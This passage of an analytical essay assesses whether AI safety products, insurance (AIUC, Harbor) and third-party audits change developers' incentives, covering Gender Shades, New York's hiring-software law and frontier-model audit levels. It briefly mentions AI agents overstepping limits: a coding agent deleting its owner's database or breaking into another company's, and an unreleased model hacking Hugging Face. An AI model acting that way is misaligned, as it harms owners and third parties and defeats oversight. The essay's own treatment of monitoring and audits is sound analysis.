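The investor Geoff Ralston has a larger financial interest. His Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund has invested in Apollo and in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston likens AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that he thinks helped the internet economy grow by making people trust it. Yet he concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work against some of the gravest dangers, including threats to human existence from AI with the wrong aims, which Apollo was set up to reduce.

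### Safety that pays for itself

The alignment tax is the extra cost of building a safe AI system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that this cost can be negative, because some safety work makes a system more useful. If Larkline's filter costs $24,000 a month and brings in $50,000 a month from phone companies that would not otherwise have become customers, Larkline's alignment tax is -$26,000 a month.

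The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. The technique made models less toxic, but it also made them much better at following instructions, so every leading developer adopted it. Anthropic reported in 2022 that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lost some ability when trained this way, while larger models became more capable.

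Readers of the essay raised good objections. The people comparing answers reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the gain in usefulness may come entirely from rewarding helpfulness. If a developer told them to ignore harmlessness, the model might become even more useful, which would mean that rewarding harmlessness does reduce usefulness. The developer could also have spent the money on something more profitable. Suppose $1 million of safety work raises its income by $2 million, but $1 million of new features would raise it by $3 million. The safety work is profitable, but a developer with only $1 million to spend will still choose the features.

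Another reader pointed out that safety work could make AI more useful on average even if a safe AGI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The essay's reply accepted this. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* later repeated the claim that safety techniques can improve performance, and compared them to the design of the F-16 fighter, which military leaders at first dismissed as naive. The comparison may persuade sceptical investors, but it isn't evidence of how common such techniques are.

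A safety technique with a negative alignment tax reduces harm without changing anyone's incentives. Developers adopt it because it already benefits them, so by itself it is an incremental change. A product can change the cost of unsafe conduct only by affecting what someone other than the developer does.

### Buyers who can compare

The simplest way for safety products to change incentives is through customers. Somebody measures the safety of competing AI systems, buyers compare the results, and the safer developer wins contracts. Its rivals then have to improve or lose income. This works only if buyers care about the harm being measured and can afford to switch.

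Larkline's sadder goodbye raises its income by a tenth. If some phone companies threaten to leave unless Larkline drops the sadder goodbye, Larkline loses money by refusing only if those companies provide more than one eleventh of its income. That isn't a large share, but each company would have to know about the lost sleep and care enough to give up a popular service.

The weakest step is getting buyers to care about harm to strangers, because customers mostly pay to protect themselves. The usual reply is that a harm to the customer and a harm to a stranger can have the same cause. A monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting its owner's database might also stop it from breaking into another company's. This works only if the owner leaves both protections on. If checking for break-ins slows the agent down and the owner doesn't expect to pay for them, the owner has a reason to switch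 that check off. Making the owner liable for break-ins would remove this reason, but then much of the incentive would come from the law rather than the product.

Businesses seem to want some assurance about the AI agents they buy. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certificate with more than 50 requirements covering risks such as data leaks and unauthorized actions by agents. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, obtained it. In InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, co-founder Mati Staniszewski presents the certificate as a way to help companies use ElevenLabs' agents "at scale with confidence". That is a reason to expect more sales, though he gives no figures for sales won because of the certificate.

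Certificates are hard to compare. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which of its systems to submit and which data and tools the audit covers. The seller also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate after very different amounts of scrutiny. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent and model versions the audit covered, which is feasible for a large bank but probably not for the people who talk to its agent.

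### Insurers who set a price or refuse cover

Insurers could do this checking for everyone, an idea that *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) summarises as "The premium becomes the audit." An insurer inspects a company's safeguards and charges less if they are good, or refuses cover if they are bad. The company improves its safeguards to get a lower premium, and eventually its customers refuse to deal with uninsured companies.

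#### What insurance adds

Insurance doesn't automatically make a company more careful. Suppose Larkline's chatbot causes 100 serious injuries a year, and one in ten leads to a successful claim for $1 million. Without insurance, Larkline can expect to pay $10 million a year, or $3 million if the filter cuts injuries to 30. The filter costs $288,000 a year, so Larkline already has a strong financial reason to use it. If Larkline buys insurance at a fixed price of $10 million, the insurer pays the claims and Larkline loses most of its reason to keep the filter running. A premium that falls by $7 million when the filter is on only restores the incentive Larkline had without insurance.

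An insurer can still help. It sees claims from many companies, so it may learn which safeguards work sooner than any one of them would. It also turns a rare future loss into a yearly bill, which a manager may take more seriously.

Insurance could change incentives most for disasters that would bankrupt the company. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $5 million. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $25 million of expected damage but save the owners only $2.5 million, so they won't buy it. If they had to insure the full $50 billion at a fair price, they would buy the safeguard, because it would cut their premium by $25 million a year. No company would choose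 to buy that much cover, so presumably a law would have to require it.

An insurer prices the claims that the law allows, so if victims couldn't sue over lost sleep, the premium wouldn't reflect it in any of these cases.

#### What AIUC sells

AIUC offers insurance, a standard and certification for AI agents. VentureBeat describes its founder as an early Anthropic hire, and Fortune (2025) reports that its first investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. It started with $15 million in July 2025, and Neely reports that it had raised $40 million by September 2026.

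TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements an AI system presents as true). Both mostly harm businesses that use the AI agents.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while auditors it has accredited collect the other evidence. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would lose them money through claims on the agents they had certified. This incentive distinguishes AIUC from a rating agency, but its strength depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays itself. According to TBPN Digest, traditional insurers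 back the policy, so they may bear much of the loss.

Another startup ties monitoring even more closely to insurance. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. A vendor that pays for what its monitor misses has a reason to keep improving the monitor after the sale.

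#### Insurers that leave AI out

Many established insurers, by contrast, are trying to avoid covering AI risks. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude these risks from business policies. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence adds Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity to the list. Berkley's exclusion applies to three kinds of policy, including those that protect directors from lawsuits, and removes cover for any claim arising from AI.

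Verisk, a company whose standard wording many US insurers use, has also written three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes claims for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected most kinds of policy to get some AI exclusion quickly, but thought some insurers would charge extra for the risk instead.

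An insurance exclusion could still change a developer's conduct. If a phone company's insurer stops covering injuries caused by chatbots, the phone company might demand a better filter from Larkline, the chatbot's developer, or a promise to pay any claims, or it might carry on without insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers would do better to reward good safeguards, which would at least show Larkline what to improve.

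#### Too big to insure

The weakest step is setting the price. EconoFact notes that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict losses, and the problem is worst for the largest developers. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person put the figure much lower, but everyone the newspaper asked agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI used, said the insurance industry broadly lacked enough capacity to cover companies that build models.

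Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it filed to go public in October 2026. It said a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). It added that its existing policy might not provide "sufficient coverage" for the scale of the harm, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Insurance could therefore add the least for catastrophic incidents, although in theory that is where it could add the most.

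There is little public evidence that insurers have made any developer safer. ElevenLabs passed AIUC's tests, but it may already have met the requirements. Developers' best-documented response to a shortage of insurance is to look for other ways to fund losses. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money and creating its own insurance vehicle, and Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A company that sets money aside still bears its own losses, which gives it some reason to be careful.

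Other pressures can work against that care. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) notes that Anthropic also warned investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) objects that the company wrote far more about dangers to shareholders than about dangers to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Insurance has the same limit, because it protects the policyholder from claims and helps other people only to the extent that they can make a claim.

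### Tools that make a law practical

A legislator who wants to require a safety measure has to show that companies can carry it out. BlueDot summarizes the third route as "If companies can purchase safety, then governments can mandate safety." A vendor builds a tool, early customers show that it works and what it costs, and a legislature then requires everyone to use it or match its results.

Before anyone had built a self-harm filter, a law requiring chatbot companies to catch seven in ten dangerous conversations might have put them out of business. Larkline's experience shows that such a law would cost it $24,000 a month, or 0.6 per cent of its income, so it could no longer call the requirement impossible. It might even support the law, because rivals that had saved money by going without a filter would have to pay the same cost.

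Such a law would keep the filter in place even if Larkline no longer wanted it, and would take one decision away from the company. It would therefore be slightly transformative by the four-question test. The filter would also influence what the law covered. Legislators can easily require a filter that is already on sale, so they may write a law about self-harm and postpone action on lost sleep.

The argument is weakest in the step from a possible law to an actual one. OpenAI's monitoring of its own training and testing uses roughly 20 per cent extra computing power. Legislators can use that figure to estimate the burden of a requirement, but opponents could also cite it as a reason to reject one, and in late 2026 no US federal law required anything similar. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a technical safeguard, but no safety vendor's product seems to have prompted it.

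The evidence from AI is still mostly about feasibility. Older industries, such as car manufacturing, have longer histories of tools that later became compulsory.

### Safety companies as a lobby

A company that sells AI safety products gains customers when rules become stricter. As the safety industry grows, it can hire lobbyists, supply experts and give legislators an ally that understands the technology. Officials would then hear from businesses on both sides of a dispute over a new rule.

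The weakest step is the assumption that these companies will ask for the rules that reduce harm most. Larkline's filter vendor would gain from a law requiring filters but not from a ban on charging by the hour. It might also avoid any campaign that annoyed Larkline, its customer. An insurer's interests are mixed too, because it sells more cover when companies fear lawsuits but pays out more when the lawsuits succeed.

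Safety companies have begun to take part in making rules. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* comments on good practice for the use of AI in finance that the Financial Stability Board, an international body, was drafting. It agrees with the main benefits and risks the board described. The response shows that AIUC can give its views to the board, but not that those views changed anything.

AIUC may also prefer rules that few people oppose. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Upstarts Media that insurance is meant to be "the one thing we can all agree on", whether people want to speed AI up or fear it. Insurance could therefore win support from developers who would fight a liability law, and it could also give legislators a reason to leave the matter to insurers.

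Apollo Research's proposals in September 2026 are better evidence, because Apollo was asking more of its own customers. It argued that testing only the finished version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It called for evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and for public reports of what they find. Developers might well dislike both proposals and may not agree to them. The proposals show that a vendor can press developers for more than they currently offer, but they don't prove that Apollo puts its mission before its income, because it would presumably gain work from the first.

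### Whether safety companies drift

All four routes depend on companies continuing to care about safety, or at least to sell it, and critics doubt that they will. Suppose the vendor of Larkline's filter notices that its software can also detect when a user is about to say goodnight. Larkline pays $20,000 a month for the filter but might pay $100,000 for a tool that uses this ability to keep users talking. The vendor could agree to build the tool in order to fund better filters, hire engineers for it, and within a few years have most of its staff working on keeping users talking, even though each decision seemed reasonable at the time.

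BlueDot agrees that many startups with a strong safety purpose will drift into making AI more capable or into more profitable markets nearby. It considers such changes normal for a startup and sometimes good, because the original plan may have been wrong, and a startup that gets rich from a dull product can later afford to build a more important one. But the argument works only if the founders return to safety, and by then their investors may prefer the dull product.

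Defenders of startups also say there are too few examples to establish drift as a pattern. The two usual examples are OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit committed to safety, added a for-profit company in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more careful company, which now competes to build the most capable models and has withdrawn its promise to stop training if it couldn't control them. The State of AI reports that Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, called the work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

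Anthropic has drifted from some of its commitments, but it has also resisted commercial pressure. It risked a $200 million government contract by refusing to drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Both companies build AI models, so they face the race described earlier much more directly than a firm that sells monitors or insurance. Their example is therefore weaker evidence about safety vendors. Most of those vendors are too young to have drifted far, and even a long record without drift would leave much uncertainty if it covered few companies. If someone followed ten randomly chosen vendors for ten years and none drifted, the true rate of drift over that time could still plausibly be as high as 26 per cent.

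Some pressures appear at the start. Luthien, another safety nonprofit, announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation partly because a startup programme it had joined accepted only for-profit companies. It also complained that grants arrived too slowly for the market it wanted to influence. Transformative social innovation theory would predict this change, since an initiative often has to take the form its host requires.

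Apollo has tried to protect itself by reserving the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts about AI. The board had three seats when Apollo announced this, so mission directors would hold a third of the votes then and again once it had six. Their seats give them a say and access to information, but unless they also have a veto, the other directors can outvote them when a profitable contract conflicts with the mission.

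## What audits and standards have changed at AI companies

Most safety vendors are too young to have much of a record, but outsiders have been auditing AI systems since at least 2018. In a third-party audit, an outside body assesses a company or system against stated claims or standards. By itself, an audit only produces information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that a company is accountable to people only if they can demand information from it, discuss that information with it, and punish it if necessary. An audit's effect therefore depends on who sees the result and what they can do about it.

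### Gender Shades

The best-known success didn't need a law. *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. None of the companies had commissioned the audit, though Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm at the time. Buolamwini and Gebru ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries through the software and published the error rates. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8 per cent on every system, while for darker-skinned women it was 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, 34.5 per cent for Face++ and 34.7 per cent for IBM.

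All three companies released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17.0 per cent at IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. This suggests that the publicity made a difference, but it isn't conclusive, because without earlier results Amazon and Kairos may have been improving too.

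Software that fails on a third of darker-skinned women is a worse product, and the companies could fix it without giving up a source of income. Larkline also had little to lose when it bought its self-harm filter, but it would lose money if it let its users sleep.

Better accuracy also did nothing for people who didn't want the police to scan their faces at all. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police without a federal law regulating it. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but nobody can say how much they influenced these decisions compared with the protests.

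### New York's law on hiring software

New York City tried to make audits routine with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law covers employers that use certain software to score or select job applicants. They must pay for an independent audit each year, publish a summary of the results on their websites, and tell applicants that they use the software.

The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. An impact ratio is the share of one group that the software selects, divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software selects men twice as often as women can comply by disclosing the ratio.

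#### Who published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits by 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, carries the most weight, or overrules other factors such as a recruiter's view. Each employer judges for itself whether that is so, and a missing report therefore doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result **null compliance**, meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law.

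Companies helped create this loophole. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and an analysis of public comments on the city's draft rules. Software vendors lobbied for narrower definitions, while civil society groups warned that employers would use the wording to exempt themselves. This looks like a mild form of capture, since companies reshaped a rule meant to expose them.

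#### What the auditors saw

Most of the auditors liked the aims of the law but didn't think it worked well. They worked for employers, but the data they needed often belonged to software vendors, and the law didn't require vendors to hand it over. The guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could have picked whichever records gave the best result.

Wright and colleagues also report that several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then kept it private. Auditors said that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports that the students found were that low.

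A lawyer might well have advised those clients not to publish. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to federal regulators and rejected applicants, who can bring expensive cases. Failing to publish carries a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories and later removed it, though the employer may have stopped using the software in New York. The law changed employers' incentives partly in the wrong direction, because it made publishing an honest report riskier than not publishing one.

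#### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find for *Auditing the Audits*. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so employers were publishing some unfavourable results.

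Even these figures may overstate how fair the software is, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose that software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and that another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, women would have the higher selection rate, and the ratio for men would be 0.79. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that in the worst case 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, 28 per cent of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

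Employers may also use data pooled from other employers with the same software. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to share some of the same underlying results, so an applicant to JetBlue can't tell how the software treats people who apply there. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for also letting auditors combine different jobs. If software favours men two to one for warehouse jobs and women two to one for office jobs, the combined ratio can be 1, which indicates equal treatment. Some audits didn't use real applicants, and at least one used randomly generated scores.

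#### Enforcement

The city relied on complaints to find offenders. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had received none by September 2024. This isn't surprising, because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them.

The latest official review of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law came from the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 and covered July 2023 to June 2025. It found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's office said the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, which is when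 enforcement matters most (statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

New York City has promised to improve its enforcement of Local Law 144, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts the bias audits the law requires, so it would presumably gain from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper warns employers to expect more pressure. If fines become likely, employers may have more reason to publish their audit results.

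#### What employers did

The clearest change in behaviour came from an employer that told Wright and colleagues it had chosen not to use hiring software for jobs in New York, though it used it elsewhere. It is unclear whether this made its hiring fairer, because human recruiters can discriminate too and no law requires employers to publish audits of them.

Some employers improved their procedures. One auditor said the law had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss the risks. Some audit firms also went beyond the legal minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) describes audits that cover an employer's governance and risk assessment as well as its impact ratios. Others have made the minimum cheaper. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) presents a tool from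 its authors' firm, Eticas, that automates the required tests, and describes weaknesses in those tests. Cheaper audits may help willing employers, but cost hardly explains why a company would pay for an audit and then hide it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which took part in the interviews with auditors, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. That may be too strong a claim about fairness, because employers published too little to show whether discrimination rose or fell.

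### When an audit meets the standard

An audit can meet a detailed standard and still fall short of its purpose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. A crime-scene sample often contains DNA from several people. An analyst estimates how many, and the software calculates how much more likely the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed than if the suspect had not.

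A laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. Jin and colleagues count this as an audit, although the laboratory is responsible for checking its own system. Some reports suggest that the software's developer did part of the testing.

The standard for these tests, ASB 018, dates from 2020. One of its aims is to establish which kinds of samples the software can analyse reliably, so that laboratories don't use it on others. The researchers found five public reports, all on a program called STRmix. On a deliberately lenient reading, all five complied with the standard, but none used the software's errors to limit which kinds of samples laboratories could use it on.

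One report gave false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although the laboratory had not defined an acceptable rate. In another, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Two other laboratories avoided such mistakes by giving the software the true number of contributors, which analysts don't know in a real case.

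The standard's wording allows all this. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, but not to measure how wrong estimates affect accuracy. It also requires "sufficient" studies without specifying a number.

Laboratories may have a reason to leave limits out of their audits. In two cases, federal courts excluded results from such software because the samples fell outside limits that the laboratories' own audits had set. A laboratory whose audits set no limits is less exposed to such a ruling. In another case, a court counted compliance with standards, including ASB 018, in favour of admitting the evidence. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether laboratories respond to these incentives.

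The sample is also small, with five of the probably around 100 such reports in the United States. Three of the five predate the standard, and only one claims to comply with it. The study therefore shows what the standard permits, but not how often laboratories do what it permits.

### Audit washing

Audit washing means using an inadequate audit to make a system or company look accountable. It requires a poor audit and someone who presents it as a good one. The genotyping study gives strong evidence that poor audits can pass, and the court's reasoning shows how a judge might give such an audit too much weight. Neither shows that any laboratory meant to mislead a court or that STRmix is generally unreliable.

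Gerchick and colleagues describe several audits from New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, came with a red, yellow and green dashboard on which every result was green. One auditor passed tools even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published case of it failing a tool.

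Audit washing creates a false impression through what people claim about an audit's figures, so an employer that publishes its impact ratios without comment is not audit washing, even if the audit is poor.

### Audits of the most capable models

Hiring software and DNA programs do one job each, which makes them relatively easy to audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system for auditing the developers of the most capable models. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and assess the whole company as well as its products. The proposal has four levels of assurance, each relying less on trust in the company than the one before.

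| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; deeper access, internal records and staff interviews | Problems outside the areas sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
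| 3. High | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; inspections at short notice and tamper-evident records | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but it provides little information about the company's other models, and the auditor has to trust much of what the company says. The proposal concedes that some professions wouldn't call this an audit.

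Level 1 is nonetheless the highest level that current audits reach, mainly because developers decide how much outsiders can see. As of December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. The few with more access usually worked under private contracts, and developers could influence what they tested, when, and what they published. Assessments also covered a system at only one point in time, and companies often changed their systems afterwards. Levels 3 and 4 require monitoring technology that isn't ready.

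#### What outside assessments have done so far

Brundage and colleagues say the first level 1 audits include a review by METR, a research group, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They also cite an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found faults that developers then fixed. The fixes changed how the AI systems behaved, but they depended on developers giving the institutes access and choosing to act on the findings.

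The Hugging Face breach in July showed the weakness of auditing one product at a time. Even an excellent audit of ChatGPT could have missed the danger, because an unreleased model did most of the hacking. Six months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had warned about this problem, which they call portfolio blindness, and recommended that audits cover models that companies use only internally.

After the breach, METR and Redwood Research carried out a limited review. A level 2 audit would also have examined internal records, earlier incidents and how staff made decisions. Brundage and colleagues had expected such audits to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in them. The computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost several times the minimum price of a level 2 audit, so money is unlikely to be its main obstacle. OpenAI changed its monitoring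 after an embarrassing accident, and no outside auditor had the authority to order those changes beforehand.

#### Who pays and who audits the auditors

A developer that pays for its own audit can pick a lenient auditor and drop a strict one, as sellers of AI agents can under AIUC-1. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to AI models, so even a charity that takes no money from developers may hesitate to offend them. The next section describes an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which tested what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

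Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that standard contracts prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

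This body would give auditors something to lose by being lenient. But if audits remained voluntary, a developer that disliked strict auditors could go without an audit. The proposal would therefore work better if government buyers or insurers required audits. Its writers include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work from it. This is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though people who have done such work are also well placed to know the work's limits.

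### Promises that companies make to themselves

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by AI developers, including testing models, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model). Sixteen companies eventually signed. They paid for their own compliance, decided what to disclose, and faced no set penalty for falling short.

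*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over 50 per cent. Eleven of the companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

A low score may mean that a company did little or just that it disclosed little about its work. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so low scores for securing model weights are weak evidence of poor protection. A high score doesn't show that a company acted because of its promise. OpenAI, for instance, brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before the White House asked for such testing.

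Many developers have also written safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments, but each company writes its own, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the threshold.

Competition has affected the revisions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic retreated further in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to stop training. Both decisions fit the models of AI races.

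A framework can still influence a decision while it remains in force. OpenAI's policy was one of several reasons it paused part of its training in 2026. A written threshold at least makes it harder for managers to carry on without explaining their decision to staff and outsiders.

Frameworks also leave out many ordinary harms. According to Brundage and colleagues, company policies only partially cover risks such as addiction to AI, emotional dependence on it and self-harm, and the new safety laws in California and New York don't cover them at all. Larkline could keep its users awake every night while fully complying with an excellent framework for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

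### Europe's unfinished standards

A standard matters more when a law relies on it. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Once the European Commission has formally accepted a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company can try to prove compliance another way, but following the standard is usually safer.

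A joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, does the work. Experts from the national standards organisations write the drafts, and most have employers who pay for their time. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies, and that only about a tenth represented civil society.

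Companies have a legitimate place on such a committee because they know how the systems work and will have to follow the rules. But they also gain if the standard requires little. A few vague verbs were enough to weaken the genotyping standard, so a company might be able to weaken a European one just by replacing "measure" with "consider" in a draft that hardly anyone outside the industry reads. There is no proof that this has happened, but charities and trade unions can rarely afford to send someone to years of meetings to prevent it.

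The standards are also late. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025, but the first draft written specifically for the Act, on how companies should manage the quality of their AI systems, didn't reach public consultation until that October. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, partly because the standards weren't ready. Supporters of safety companies argue that available tools make a law easier to pass. The Commission's proposal shows that missing standards can also become an argument for applying an existing law later.

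In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act.

### Systems, procedures and incentives

The table sorts these cases by what changed.

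| Audit or standard | Who saw the results | System's behaviour | Company's procedures | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Everyone | Far fewer errors | Unclear | Pressure from publicity |
| Local Law 144 | Everyone, if the employer published | One employer avoided such software in New York; otherwise unclear | Better records at some employers | Bad results became riskier to publish |
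| Genotyping standard | Mainly courts | No known change | Little sign of change | Compliance can help in court |
| Tests of the most capable models | Developers; the public saw part | Some faults fixed before release | Some outside review | Little change |
| Voluntary commitments and frameworks | The public saw part | Hard to attribute | Thresholds and tests | Some pressure to keep promises |
| European AI standards | Not yet in use | Too early | Companies are preparing | Legal protection for those who comply |

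AI systems improved most clearly when outsiders could measure a fault, publish the results and repeat the test, and when fixing it didn't threaten the company's income. Changes in procedures are harder to assess. A new document may help engineers catch a fault, or it may meet a requirement on paper without serving its purpose.

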